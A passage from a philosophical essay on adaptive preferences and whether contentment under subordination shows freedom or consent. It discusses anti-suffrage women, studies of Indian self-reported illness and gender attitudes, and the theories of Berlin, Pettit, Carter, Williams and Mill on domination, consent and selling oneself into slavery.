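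His method also has a weakness that Mill's critics would recognise. A historian can treat grumbling as confirmation that the contentment was a performance, and can explain an absence of grumbling by saying that the grumblers hid it well. People also perform for their friends, and a slave who was fond of his master would have had good reason to hide it from the other slaves.

### Women who campaigned against their own vote

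Concealment can't explain why some women organised against their own enfranchisement. The novelist Mary Augusta Ward published *An Appeal Against Female Suffrage* in 1889 with the signatures of 104 women, and some 2,000 more signed a protest supporting it. The appeal welcomed women's education and their work in local affairs, but held that women's normal experience could never equip them to judge foreign policy or constitutional change as well as men, and that pursuing "mere outward equality" was demoralising. A newspaper report headed *Advocates of Female Suffrage* described the signatories as mostly distinguished for being the wives of their husbands. The Spectator's *The Women's Protest Against Women's Suffrage* admired the appeal, but expected the suffragist Millicent Fawcett to say that nothing had done more than the appeal itself to prove women's intellectual fitness to vote.

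In November 1895, Massachusetts held a non-binding referendum on whether women should vote in municipal elections. Women could vote in it because it was open to anyone qualified to vote for school committees.

| | Yes | No | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 86,970 | 186,976 | 32% |
| Women | 22,204 | 861 | 96% |

Both sides claimed the women's vote as a victory, according to Acton Historical Society's *Acton Women's 1895 Vote* (2016). Suffragists pointed to the 96 per cent of women voters who voted in favour. Their opponents pointed to the turnout. The Lincoln Historical Society reports that only 7 per cent of eligible women registered and 4 per cent voted. The share of Massachusetts women who wanted the vote could have been anywhere from about 4 per cent, if every woman who stayed at home was opposed, to about 96 per cent, if those women thought like the ones who voted.

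The National Park Service's *Anti-Suffrage in Massachusetts* reports that the women opponents urged women to stay away and declared in advance that their silence would mean "opposition or indifference", not consent. But one side can't decide what other people's silence means. Many women must have stayed at home for more ordinary reasons. To vote, a woman first had to appear before the registrars, and the Acton paper called the five who did so in one village "brave ladies". Some suffragists wanted to boycott the non-binding vote, and a woman who opposed women's voting had to register as a voter to say so. About half of the qualified men didn't answer the question either, and nobody concluded that they were indifferent to having the vote themselves.

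Women behaved differently when voting had consequences, as in New Zealand, which gave them the parliamentary vote in 1893. About 78 per cent of adult women registered for the first election and about 85 per cent of those voted, so about two-thirds of the colony's adult women took part. The two places differed in many ways, so we can't infer from New Zealand what Massachusetts women wanted, but the comparison does show that turnout at a straw poll is a bad measure of it.

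The women who actively opposed suffrage are more informative than those who stayed at home. Their association had more than 35,000 members by 1915. Many gave their reasons and answered critics in print for decades, so they would pass Westlund's test for self-governance. According to Mass Moments, some historians see them as upper-class wives and mothers who feared for their position, but a study of their speeches and writings found that most were single, college-educated and employed. If the study is right, these women are close to the educated, self-supporting witnesses that Mill's argument needed.

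The women who opposed suffrage weren't wholly independent witnesses. Two men, including the editor who printed it, had encouraged Ward's appeal. In Boston, a state senator whose wife and daughter belonged to the opponents' committee urged the women to petition. Many of the leaders also belonged to rich old families, and some of their arguments show that they feared the votes of immigrant and working-class women. A woman with that fear might reasonably prefer that no women voted. She would be sacrificing some of women's interests to defend her class, which is closer to compromise than to endorsing women's exclusion. Still, anyone who attributes all these women's views to training or self-interest should be prepared to explain the suffragists' views the same way, since the suffragists came from similar schools and also had interests.

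### Whether poor Indians under-report illness

Sen later supported his point about the widows near Calcutta with a much larger example. Kerala, where Indians live longest and are best educated, also has the highest rates of reported illness, while Bihar, which does badly on both counts, has some of the lowest. People in Bihar probably report less illness because they have seen fewer doctors and regard more of their ailments as normal, not because they are healthier.

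*Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (S. V. Subramanian and colleagues, 2009) tests an apparent implication of this idea for individuals. If deprivation stops people noticing or mentioning illness, Indians with little education should report less of it than educated Indians. The paper uses nationally representative data from the National Family Health Survey of 1998–99 and the National Sample Survey of 1995–96 and 2004, with measures including recent sickness and poor self-rated health. People with no education reported more ill health than people with the most education, as one would expect if their reports were broadly accurate.

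This is strong evidence against the crude view that the poor say they are well whatever their condition. It is weaker evidence that they report illness as fully as the rich. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 per cent of uneducated people are ill and half of them say so, while 12 per cent of educated people are ill and five in six say so. Reported illness would then be 20 and 10 per cent, a ratio of two to one, although the true ratio is more than three to one. A government that relied on the reports would send help to the right people, but too little of it. Sen's comparison of Kerala with Bihar is also compatible with the new result, because neighbours who share a standard of normal health can report the differences among themselves accurately even if they all underreport illness.

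Neither finding reveals much about contentment, since a man who says he was ill last month may still be resigned to it.

### Affection with conditions

Psychologists have measured more directly whether women accept ideas that keep them subordinate. Peter Glick, Susan Fiske and colleagues questioned more than 15,000 men and women in 19 countries about two kinds of sexism for *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy* (2000). *Hostile sexism* is the view that women are trying to get power over men and deserve resentment for it. *Benevolent sexism* is the affectionate view that women are purer than men and that men ought to cherish and protect them. Ellen's husband probably holds a view like this second one.

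Women in these samples mostly rejected hostile sexism but were much more willing to accept benevolent sexism. In four of the countries (Botswana, Cuba, Nigeria and South Africa), women endorsed it more strongly than men. The contrast was greatest in the countries where sexism was strongest. Countries with higher average scores on either scale scored lower on international indices of gender equality.

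Glick and Fiske argue that women who face more hostility have more need of protectors. If so, the figures fit compromise, and these women's acceptance is a sensible bargain, much as the Pirzadi women described the veil. But the same figures fit adaptation, since a girl raised where everyone praises women's purity may come to believe in it. They also fit endorsement, because some of the statements are pleasant ones that a free woman might accept. Each person was surveyed only once, and the samples, many of them students, were not nationally representative. A correlation across 19 countries also can't show that inequality produces the attitude.

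### Whether the worst off defend the system most

John Jost and other psychologists developed *system justification theory*, according to which people are motivated to believe that their social arrangements are fair. In its strongest form, the theory predicts that people harmed by an arrangement will defend it more than those who benefit. Because they take part in an arrangement that hurts them, they would feel more dissonance, which they could reduce by deciding that the arrangement is fair, much as Elster's fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

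*Social Inequality and the Reduction of Ideological Dissonance on Behalf of the System* (Jost, Pelham and colleagues, 2003) reported five studies of American survey data that seemed to confirm the prediction. Low-income and African American respondents were more willing than others to limit people's right to criticise the government. Poorer Latinos were more likely than richer ones to trust government officials. Low-income respondents were also more likely than high-income ones to say that large pay differences are needed to make people work hard.

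Mark Brandt (2013) repeated the test on a far larger scale in *Do the Disadvantaged Legitimize the Social System?* He used two long-running American surveys and the World Values Survey, with 151,794 respondents, to compare how much people of higher and lower status trusted government and other institutions. On average, the relationship was close to zero or the reverse of the one predicted, with the better off more trusting. Nor did he find good evidence that the predicted effect appears where inequality is greater, as the dissonance explanation suggests it should. Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020) then collected 66 new samples totaling 12,788 people from 30 countries. Those who placed themselves higher in society saw it as more legitimate. The researchers tested eight other variables that might reverse this pattern, and none did.

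The strong prediction has therefore failed as a general rule. The 2003 results may be real for those questions in those years, but anyone who searches enough surveys will find some questions on which the poor are more conservative than the better-off. Trusting a government is also different from believing that one's own low position is deserved, since a poor man can trust the government because it pays his pension.

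However, a critic like Mill needs only the claim that subordinates are more accepting than they would be without training and dependence, not the strong prediction. On a ten-point scale, if poor people rate the system at 5 but would have rated it at 2 if they had seen their situation clearly, they have adapted a good deal, even if rich people rate it at 7. Comparing rich and poor cannot measure that difference, because rich people's ratings don't show how poor people would have rated the system without training and dependence.

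### What happens when somebody closes the exit

An experiment can come closer because it can change one option and leave the rest alone. Kristin Laurin, Steven Shepherd and Aaron Kay (2010) did this in *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo*. In one of their three experiments, participants in Canada read that leaving the country would become either harder or easier. They then considered inequality between men and women, which has nothing to do with emigration. Those who had read that leaving would become harder were more inclined to see the inequality as legitimate.

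Of the evidence here, this comes closest to Elster's own definition. The participants had learned nothing new about men and women, and nobody had argued with them. Reading that it would be hard to leave their country was enough to make its inequality between men and women seem fairer to them. But the effect appeared within minutes, in people who had read one article and probably weren't planning to emigrate. It shows that the mechanism exists, but gives little indication of how much of a wife's contentment after twenty years of marriage it could explain.

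People also sometimes want a thing more because somebody forbids it. Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, found that the response depends on how final the restriction seems. Participants who read that a lower speed limit was definitely coming tended to approve of it, while those who read that it would probably come tended to resent it. If this holds outside the laboratory, it would help explain why discontent often grows when reform begins. Once women's suffrage looked possible, its absence became something to resent. Douglass, too, planned to escape once he could see how he might do it.

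### New channels and new lessons

If conditions change and researchers keep asking, they can learn something that a single survey can't reveal. But what they should expect depends on what has changed:

| History | A safe, private interview | The option opens | A new message, with the same options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Same answer | She stays | Same answer, unless it persuades her |
| Adaptation | Same answer | The old wish may return | The wish may return, or form for the first time |
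| Compromise | She says what she would rather have | She takes it | No change in what she wants |
| Concealment | She complains | She takes it if she dares | She may speak up if complaint now seems respectable |

Mill proposed to open the options. Most of the good studies have looked at new messages, which are cheaper to supply.

For *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003. Cable television reached 21 of the villages in that time. Jensen and Oster compared changes in attitudes there with changes in villages that already had cable or still lacked it. This comparison accounts for fixed differences between villages, but it would be misleading if cable companies chose places where attitudes were changing anyway. They checked earlier trends and found no sign of this.

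Women were asked whether a husband would be justified in beating his wife in several situations, such as when she neglected the house. After cable television arrived, they accepted beating in fewer of these situations. They were also less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and reported more say in household decisions. Jensen and Oster estimate that 45 to 70 per cent of the gap in such attitudes between the villages and the cities closed within two years, though nobody had changed the law or opened a shelter. The most popular programmes were serials about city families, whose women often had more education and freedom than the viewers.

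So quick a change is hard to reconcile with the idea that these women had endorsed wife-beating after considering the alternatives. It fits adaptation by lifelong habit, as Sen and Nussbaum describe it. But some of the women may have always hated being hit and only now discovered that respectable people said so. Others may have learned from television which answer an educated interviewer would like. Jensen and Oster also report a fall in births, which makes it less likely that the women changed only their answers, though the fall is evidence about a different attitude.

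*Reshaping Adolescents' Gender Attitudes*, by Diva Dhar, Tarun Jain and Seema Jayachandran (2022), has a stronger design because the researchers randomly chose which schools received the programme. The study covered 314 government schools and about 14,000 pupils in the northern Indian state of Haryana. In the chosen schools, a women's rights organisation led regular classroom discussions about gender equality for more than two years. Afterwards, pupils there were more supportive of equality by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers equate to converting 16 per cent of regressive attitudes. The pupils also reported more equal behaviour, with boys doing more housework. The effects were still present two years after the classes stopped.

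After two years of discussion, pupils know what the organisers want to hear. The researchers therefore measured how prone each pupil was to give socially approved answers, and found no sign that this explained the result. The persistence of the change also counts against that explanation. The results don't show whether the girls who were persuaded had been wrong about themselves before. The programme also left 84 per cent of regressive attitudes unchanged. Some of those pupils may have considered the case for equality seriously and rejected it. Others still lived in homes where agreeing with it would have got them into trouble.

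### Women's happiness after 1970

The longest record of change seems at first to count against Mill. *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness* (Stevenson and Wolfers 2009) uses the General Social Survey, in which Americans have reported since 1972 whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. In the 1970s women reported being somewhat happier than men. By 2006 that advantage had gone and women's reported happiness had fallen in absolute terms, even though their wages, education and legal rights had all improved. The decline relative to men also appears in other surveys and in most of the European countries studied. It isn't confined to mothers with jobs, so exhaustion from doing both paid work and housework can't fully explain it.

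A defender of the old arrangements could say that women had been content at home and that feminism had made them miserable. Elster's villagers suggest another explanation, that women became less satisfied because they now wanted more. Stevenson and Wolfers mention that women may have begun to compare themselves with men instead of with other women. They don't claim to know which explanation is right, and the survey had no question about what women were comparing their lives with.

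It isn't even certain that women became less happy. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that answers in three categories can almost never establish which group is happier on average. An invented example gives the idea:

| | Very happy | Pretty happy | Not too happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Men | 36% | 48% | 16% |

When the three answers, from "very happy" to "not too happy", are scored 3, 2 and 1, men and women both average 2.2. Raising only the score for "very happy" to 5 gives men the higher average, 2.92 to 2.8, while lowering only the score for "not too happy" to −1 gives women the higher average, 2 to 1.88. Nothing in the survey establishes which scoring is correct.

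Men and women may also use happiness scales differently. In *Reversing the Gender Gap in Happiness* (2022), Mallory Montgomery used data in which people rated imaginary characters' lives as well as their own. Women tended to give the same imaginary life a higher score than men did. Before she corrected for this, women appeared happier than men; afterward, they appeared less happy. This fits Sen's suspicion about people who expect little. If American women's standards rose after 1970, some of the fall in their reported happiness would reflect higher standards rather than worse lives.

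David Blanchflower and Alex Bryson (2024), in *The Female Happiness Paradox*, find that women report more anxiety, sadness, loneliness and bad sleep than men in almost every country and period they examined, even where women say they are happier overall. They also find that in recent years men have reported greater overall happiness than women. A woman who said in the 1972 survey that she was very happy may therefore have been truthful about her life as a whole even if she was sleeping badly.

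### Reasoning backwards from a change

Suppose that Ellen's village got something like cable television, and that a year later she wanted to practise medicine. This wouldn't show that she had wanted to all along. She may have wanted to once and stopped, or never have thought of it until she saw a woman doctor in a serial. She may also have been right that marriage suited her in 1865, and have changed since then.

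New influences train people just as old ones do. A school programme that taught girls the dignity of obedience might well shift attitudes by 0.18 standard deviations, as the Haryana programme did, and the effect might last for years. Few people who welcome the Haryana results would accept such a shift as proof that the girls had been obedient at heart, so the size and speed of the change in Haryana don't prove that the new attitude was there all along. They do show that the earlier attitude was not very firmly held, which is a reason to give it less weight as evidence that the arrangement suited the girls. But the new attitude may be no more firmly held.

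Some changes are better evidence than others. If only the options have changed and people take the new one at once, they probably ranked it higher before, because nobody has had time to teach them to prefer it. If people change their attitude after hearing a message they can check for themselves, as the women in Andhra Pradesh could check whether they were ill less often, learning is a good explanation. The evidence is also stronger if people can go back to their old life and don't. Mill's appeal to men who remembered being boys also relied on witnesses who had tried both lives, although such witnesses judge the old life by standards they acquired in the new one.

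Whether the same people changed also matters. Jensen and Oster returned to the same households, but the General Social Survey uses a new sample each time, so most of the women who answered in 2006 had not answered in 1972. Neither the lower scores in 2006 nor a daughter's refusal to live as her mother did can show that the earlier women were deceived about their lives.

Behaviour can also change while the attitude stays the same. American women won the vote nationally in August 1920, and many who had campaigned against it in Massachusetts registered that autumn. A historian with only the electoral roll might conclude that they had secretly wanted the vote all along, or that their preferences had adapted to being without it and then recovered. One of them told a reporter on election day that she hadn't believed in suffrage, "but it's come", and that she was doing her political duty, as she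 had when she fought against it.

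## What contentment shows about freedom and consent

Suppose we knew that Ellen was sincerely content. A defender of her husband's authority might conclude that she was free, because she was living as she wished, or that she had in effect agreed to his authority. Either conclusion would let a powerful man improve his position just by changing what his wife wants. Most arguments against these conclusions start from that oddity.

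### Becoming free by wanting less

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin rejected the definition of liberty as the ability to do what one wishes, which he attributed to Mill. By that definition, a man who could do little of what he wished would need only to "contract or extinguish" his wishes to become free, and a tyrant who conditioned his subjects to lose their original wishes would have liberated them. Berlin granted that the subjects would feel free, as the Stoic Epictetus felt freer than his master, but he thought the tyrant would have created the opposite of political freedom.

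Later philosophers usually discuss a contented slave rather than a tyrant's subjects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), some theorists might accept that such a slave is free, on the view that people can become freer by desiring less. Berlin compares reducing one's desires in this way to a man cutting off his wounded leg and training himself to want nothing that requires it. The man is rid of the pain and may even be serene, but he can't walk.

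Elster's distinction between adaptation and character planning makes no difference to Berlin's argument. A Stoic who has mastered her desires through years of effort is blocked from the same options as the fox, so she is no freer politically, though she may be more autonomous.

### Two doors and a doorkeeper

Philip Pettit argued in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) that Berlin should have gone further. Suppose Ellen faces two doors, with her present life behind door A and medicine behind door B. Thomas Hobbes would have said that a locked door doesn't impede her unless she wants to go through it. Berlin requires both doors to be open, whichever one she wants. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can lock either door whenever he likes. If Ellen flatters him into leaving both open, she satisfies Berlin's requirement. Pettit thinks it is as absurd to say that this makes her free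 as to say that she could free herself by adapting her wishes to a locked door.

| Situation | Is the door she wants open? | Are both doors open? | Would both stay open whatever the doorkeeper wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is locked and she wants B | No | No | No |
| B is locked and she has come to want A | Yes | No | No |
| She has charmed the doorkeeper into opening both | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody has the power to lock them | Yes | Yes | Yes |

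Pettit counts Ellen as free only in the last row. But the two steps of his argument are less alike than he suggests. When Ellen stops wanting B, only her wishes change, whereas charming the doorkeeper lets her become a doctor, which is a real gain, even if an insecure one. So someone could accept Berlin's step and reject Pettit's.

Needing to win someone over does not always make a person unfree. *Freedom*, a post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, asks why charming a husband should differ from charming a hiking partner. A woman who wants to hike with a particular friend has to get the friend to agree, but nobody thinks the friend dominates her.

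Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, provides the basis for an answer. He thinks domination is clearly objectionable because of the threat to someone's *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for flourishing in her society and that everyone can enjoy at once. The friend's freedom to stay at home is a basic liberty, so a right to the friend's company could not be one. Ellen could control her own earnings without taking any basic liberty from her husband. This is a good answer, but it means that the image of the doorkeeper can't settle by itself who is free, because we first have to work out which choices should be free from anyone else's control.

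### What it costs to please him

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a version of the older view that freedom is the absence of prevention by other people. In *How Changes in One's Preferences Can Affect One's Freedom* (2008), they report that liberals of this kind have generally treated a person's desires as irrelevant to whether she is free to do something. Carter and Kramer therefore agree with Berlin about the contented slave. But they think their theory can already explain what is wrong with having to flatter the doorkeeper, because it counts combinations of actions as well as single ones.

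Carter (2007), in *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, uses the example of a bandit who says "Your money or your life". The victim can keep her money, and she can walk away, but she can't do both. The threat leaves each action open and removes the combination. To measure someone's overall freedom, Carter considers all the sets of actions that she might perform together and weights each by the probability that other people would prevent it if she tried. In this example, the invented figures are the chances that nobody would stop Ellen:

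| What Ellen tries to do | No doorkeeper | One who wants flattery | One who is kind to everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter him and take A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Flatter him and take B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Speak her mind and take A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Speak her mind and take B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 3.96 |

In the first column, the person she flatters or speaks her mind to has no key. The vain doorkeeper halves her freedom, even if she always flatters him and he never locks a door. Her contentment doesn't affect the result, because each probability is conditional on her trying. Even if she has lost all desire to speak her mind, she is still unfree to both speak her mind and become a doctor.

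The kind doorkeeper is the difficult case because he reduces the total by only one per cent, yet Pettit says that he dominates her. The gap narrows over a lifetime. If there is a one per cent chance each year that he will turn against her, the chance that he stays kind for thirty years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent, and any plan that needs the door to stay open that long is worth correspondingly less. Carter argues more generally that the two theories define freedom differently but imply very similar judgements about who is freer than whom (the *equivalent-judgements thesis*).

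Pettit thinks Ellen can object to her husband's power over her as well as to the risk that he will use it. She has reason to worry about that risk, and about the risk that someone might one day acquire power over her, in proportion to how likely each is. But her husband already has power over her, and Pettit thinks her complaint about the power itself stays the same however unlikely he is to use it. People who think she shouldn't need anybody's permission will accept this further complaint, but those who care only about what will happen to her will not.

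Goldwater (2020), in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, tries to do without the probabilities. A prisoner doesn't become free by sitting still, because the walls interfere with him whether or not he pushes against them. Goldwater thinks that laws interfere in the same way, so being a slave entails actual interference, however gentle the master. This seems right about the law that takes Ellen's earnings. It is less convincing about decisions that the law leaves to her husband, because a husband who has not yet refused anything is only in a position to refuse, whereas a wall is already in the prisoner's way.

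The theories disagree more sharply about deception. Suppose the medical schools open and Ellen's husband tells her they are still closed. Carter asks whether other people would make her fail if she tried her best to enrol. They wouldn't, so on his account she is free to enrol despite the lie. He distinguishes not knowing that one has an option from not knowing how to use it. If a government bars a woman from medical courses at twenty, she is already unfree to operate on a patient at thirty, because she won't have learned how. Pettit counts misrepresenting an option as interference, so for him the lie alone makes Ellen unfree to enrol.

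On Carter's theory, a ruler who locks people in does not make them freer by conditioning them to like it. But suppose a ruler trains his subjects never to want to leave and then removes every lock. Carter allows that some psychological manipulation can make an action impossible. If this training does not make leaving impossible, his theory must count the subjects as free to leave, and any complaint about how the ruler treated them must appeal to a value other than freedom.

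### When nobody notices the doorkeeper

Pettit uses his *eyeball test* to decide how much protection a free person must have. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, which applies Pettit's theory to AI, explains the test as showing whether people feel dominated. It shows whether they actually are dominated only if people tend to judge their relationships accurately.

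Adaptation undermines that assumption. Ellen can look her husband in the eye, and after years of kindness it may not occur to her to do anything else. A timid woman whom nobody has power over might fail the test while Ellen passes.

In his 2026 paper, Pettit puts the test in terms of reasons instead of feelings. A free person must have no good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. Her feelings do not settle the question, since a free person may be timid and an unfree one brave. She may also discover afterwards that someone had power over her, and recognize that she was less free than she had thought. On this version, Ellen fails the test even though she feels no fear. The definition therefore still holds under adaptation, but people can no longer use the test as a quick check on themselves. An outsider can check Ellen's case by reading the statutes,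 but may have no text to consult where a husband's power rests on custom or on what the neighbours would do if his wife left.

The problem is worse for the protections Pettit recommends than for his definition. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that power need not be arbitrary if people can contest a decision when they find that it doesn't serve their interests. But a contented wife doesn't find this. Suppose that Parliament set up a court where wives could challenge their husbands' decisions, and that Ellen's husband knew it would never occur to her to use it. The court would restrain other husbands, but not him. Adaptation can therefore disable a check on his power as well as hide that power from her.

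A sister or an inspector could complain on Ellen's behalf, but they would have to say what her interests were, and she might contradict them. *Non-domination and pure negative liberty*, an article from 2012, raises a dilemma for Pettit about power that the person under it believes is in her interests. If he takes her word, her contentment makes the power harmless. If he doesn't, he seems to accept that people can be forced to be free, which he wants to avoid. Accepting this is less alarming than it sounds when the remedy is to repeal a husband's legal powers, because Ellen could still do whatever he suggested and nobody would be forcing her to do anything. It is more alarming if the inspector can order her out of the house.

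Some republicans have looked for signs of domination in the behaviour of third parties. Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett suggest asking whether it would make any practical difference if everybody learned that a particular husband was kind. Where husbands usually control their wives, an employer who heard this might offer the wife a job, which shows that the husband's power matters. Where husbands don't control their wives, the news would change nothing. This test has the advantage of not depending on what the wife notices. But the encyclopedia reports a counterexample in which a husband can keep his wife at home, and everybody knows that she is dying and depressed and doesn't want to go out. News of his kindness would change nothing, although his power is as great as ever. The same would be true if a wife's neighbours all knew that she had no interest in working, so her adaptation would mislead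 observers as well as herself.

### What makes a yes count

Carter distinguishes being free to act from acting freely, which depends on why a person does what she does. A contented person could be unfree in the first sense and still act freely, and that may be enough for consent. Simmons requires consent to be informed and voluntary. Some accounts add a more controversial requirement, that the person have a tolerable alternative.

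A patient who will die without an operation has no tolerable alternative, yet her consent to it is normally valid. Her consent would not be valid if the surgeon had poisoned her to get the work. The difference seems to be who is responsible for the lack of alternatives. The men who offered women what Mill called a Hobson's choice in marriage were collectively responsible for it, though a particular bridegroom might have opposed all the rules that created it.

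Serena Olsaretti connects alternatives to voluntariness. As Carter reports, she suggests that a person acts unfreely when she acts because she has no acceptable alternative. In one of Olsaretti's examples, Daisy is free to leave her desert city and wants to, but she stays involuntarily because she would die on the way. In another, Wendy is unfree to leave her city because an electrified fence would stop her, but she stays voluntarily because she loves it.

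This is a sensible view of Wendy, and of Ellen under endorsement. But suppose that Wendy used to long for the sea and stopped only because of the fence. When her longing disappeared, her reason for staying changed and her staying became voluntary. If voluntariness, information and an explicit yes were enough for valid consent, whoever built the fence could obtain it by waiting for her to stop wanting to leave. This is the absurdity Berlin identified about freedom, applied to consent, so the origin of someone's willingness apparently matters too.

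The origin of someone's willingness can't matter in every case, however. Couples whose parents arranged their marriages sometimes come to love each other, and few people would say that a promise they made after twenty years was worthless because of how the marriage began. If either could now leave safely, the promise has a good claim to be valid. The origin of a person's willingness seems most damaging to her consent when it was produced by the person who would gain from that consent, and when he would have had his way even if she had refused.

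Carole Pateman argued in *Women and Consent* (1980) that where people can't really refuse or withdraw consent, it is indistinguishable from habit or submission. She said that political theorists had treated women as incapable of consent and also as always consenting, so that even an explicit refusal could count as a yes. One of her examples is the English legal doctrine, associated with the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife because she had given herself to him when she married and couldn't take it back.

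Her argument applies even to a wife who is entirely willing. Under Hale's doctrine, the husband already had legal permission and would have kept it if his wife had objected. His right therefore could not come from her willingness on a particular night, though that willingness made a great difference to her and to the marriage.

Consent to a government raises a similar problem on a larger scale, since few citizens have ever had a chance to refuse. Don Herzog's *Happy Slaves* (1989), a critique of consent theory, suggests that government by consent means government that responds to the people it governs, rather than government that each of them promised to accept. This is more realistic, and critics can check whether a government is responsive. But a ruler can easily respond to subjects who have learned to ask for very little, so Herzog's standard also needs some principle about where the subjects'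 wishes came from.

### Power that produces its own acceptance

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Steven Lukes argued that political scientists defined power too narrowly. They studied who won open disputes, and some had begun to study who kept issues off the agenda. Lukes added the power to shape people's perceptions and preferences so that they have no grievance to raise. If he is right, people can exercise a great deal of power over others without any conflict.

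Contentment is also compatible with very little power over people, because they may simply agree with the arrangement. Lukes recognized that he had to show they would have wanted something different without that power. He suggested watching what people did when the power over them weakened, and pointed to low-caste Indians who had seemed to accept their rank but tried to rise, or converted to other religions, when they got the chance. Inferring what people wanted earlier from what they did after a change has limits, and this evidence isn't available where the power never weakens.

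Bernard Williams's *critical theory principle* gives a reason to discount people's acceptance of a justification without knowing what they would otherwise have wanted. According to the principle, which appears in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), their acceptance does not count if it "is produced by the coercive power which is supposedly being justified". Similarly, if a company has to show that its customers are satisfied and pays them to say so, we can reject its survey without proving that they are dissatisfied.

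The principle applies regardless of intention, so it covers the resignation that Elster thought no ruler had designed, such as Ellen's loss of interest in medicine. But it concerns the rules more directly than it concerns her husband, since he didn't bring her up. She may have given him valid permission to do many things, but the acceptance of a million wives like her doesn't support the law that put them in their husbands' power.

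### The objection that every upbringing trains somebody

Taken literally, Williams's principle excludes too much, because if training disqualifies acceptance, nobody's acceptance counts. Democratic states require children to go to school, and the schools teach that elections are a fair way to choose a government. If most adults then accept elections, a coercive power has helped to produce the acceptance that is supposed to justify it. Ellen's daughters would also have learned their belief in equality from somebody. *Feminism, Adaptive Preferences, and Social Contract Theory* (2015) acknowledges that everyone forms preferences in response to a more or less limited set of options.

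A democrat can admit that the result is partly right, because Williams's principle removes one argument for an arrangement without showing that the arrangement is unjust. The democrat can still argue that elections remove bad rulers without bloodshed, which is true whether or not schoolchildren like elections. A defender of the marriage laws who could no longer cite wives' acceptance would also need other reasons, and Mill thought there were no good ones. But this reply isn't enough for Williams. He thought that a legitimate state has to make sense to the people it governs, so he needs some of their acceptance to count.

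He therefore has to explain what "produced by" means, which he admitted was hard. A schoolteacher has power over her pupils when she teaches them that seven eights are fifty-six. Her power keeps them in the classroom, but it isn't why they go on believing the answer. They can count, and if she taught them fifty-four, they would soon discover the mistake by counting or handling money. Teachers who told girls that women can't understand anatomy could be believed for generations, provided that women stayed out of the dissecting room. So one reasonable interpretation is that power produces acceptance, in the sense that disqualifies the acceptance, when it could have produced the same acceptance whether or not the justification was any good, especially if it also stops people from checking.

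On this interpretation, democratic schooling does better than Ellen's upbringing, but a school that hides its country's crimes and punishes pupils who ask about them still produces acceptance in the bad sense, even in a democracy. The difference is one of degree, so acceptance deserves more or less weight depending on the schooling or upbringing that produced it.

In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams also suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. This test resembles Colburn's account of covert influence, and it respects people by letting them judge the explanation for themselves. However, the education that gave them the belief may also have given them the standards they judge it by. If the education was thorough enough, it would also have taught them that it was for their own good, and they would approve of it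 even after learning how it had shaped them. A belief's survival is therefore some evidence in its favour, but the test is least useful where the education has been most effective.

*Feminism, Adaptive Preferences, and Social Contract Theory* proposes a social contract test that examines both how a preference arose and whether the person can justify it. This helps with the problem of thorough training, because an arrangement passes only if free and equal people could agree to it. If they couldn't agree to a wife's subjection, training her to accept it doesn't change the result. But the test relies on a commitment to equality that a defender of the marriage laws rejects, so it is no more neutral than Brandt's. That is no reason to abandon it, though anyone who uses it should be ready to defend equality directly.

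None of these tests allows a critic to attribute a different answer to Ellen. Berlin thought that even if I know better than a man what is good for him, it doesn't follow that he has chosen it. Likewise, if Ellen's acceptance of the marriage laws doesn't count, it doesn't follow that her true self has consented to reform. Reformers also have to justify themselves without her consent, which is easier if they only take powers away from her husband than if they acquire new powers over her.

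### Selling oneself into slavery

Suppose a man is well informed and has good alternatives, nobody has pressured or trained him into it, and he still asks to become another man's slave for life. Mill considered this case in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859) and held that the law should not enforce the contract. He thought others should generally leave a person's voluntary acts alone, both out of regard for his liberty and because his choice is evidence that he finds what he chooses desirable, or at least endurable. But a man who sells himself gives up any future use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. Mill concluded that the principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

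Mill's conclusion doesn't obviously follow. People are allowed to give away all their money or risk their lives on a mountain, though they too may leave themselves with no further choices. Refusing to enforce a slavery contract can also harm the person who wants to make it. If a master would pay £500 for a man who can never leave but only £20 for a servant who can, a father who needs the money for his children is £480 worse off. If his freedom is measured by the bargains open to him, Mill's rule reduces it.

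Mill's point about evidence is stronger than his slogan. A man's choice to serve is good evidence that he finds service endurable now, but weaker evidence about how he will find it in ten years. Under an ordinary arrangement, he would give fresh evidence every day by staying. Under a contract for life, he can't leave, so his staying no longer shows that he is content. If he changes his mind, nobody has to find out, and the master can keep citing his original agreement. Refusing to enforce the contract still lets him serve for as long as he is content to.

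Mill saw that this reasoning applied much more widely. Wilhelm von Humboldt had argued that contracts involving personal relations should bind only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage by declaring that they wanted to. Mill thought this too simple, because a person who encourages someone to build a life around his promise acquires obligations to her, and there may be children. But he held that such obligations should make little difference to the legal freedom to leave, even though they matter greatly in judging whether leaving is right.

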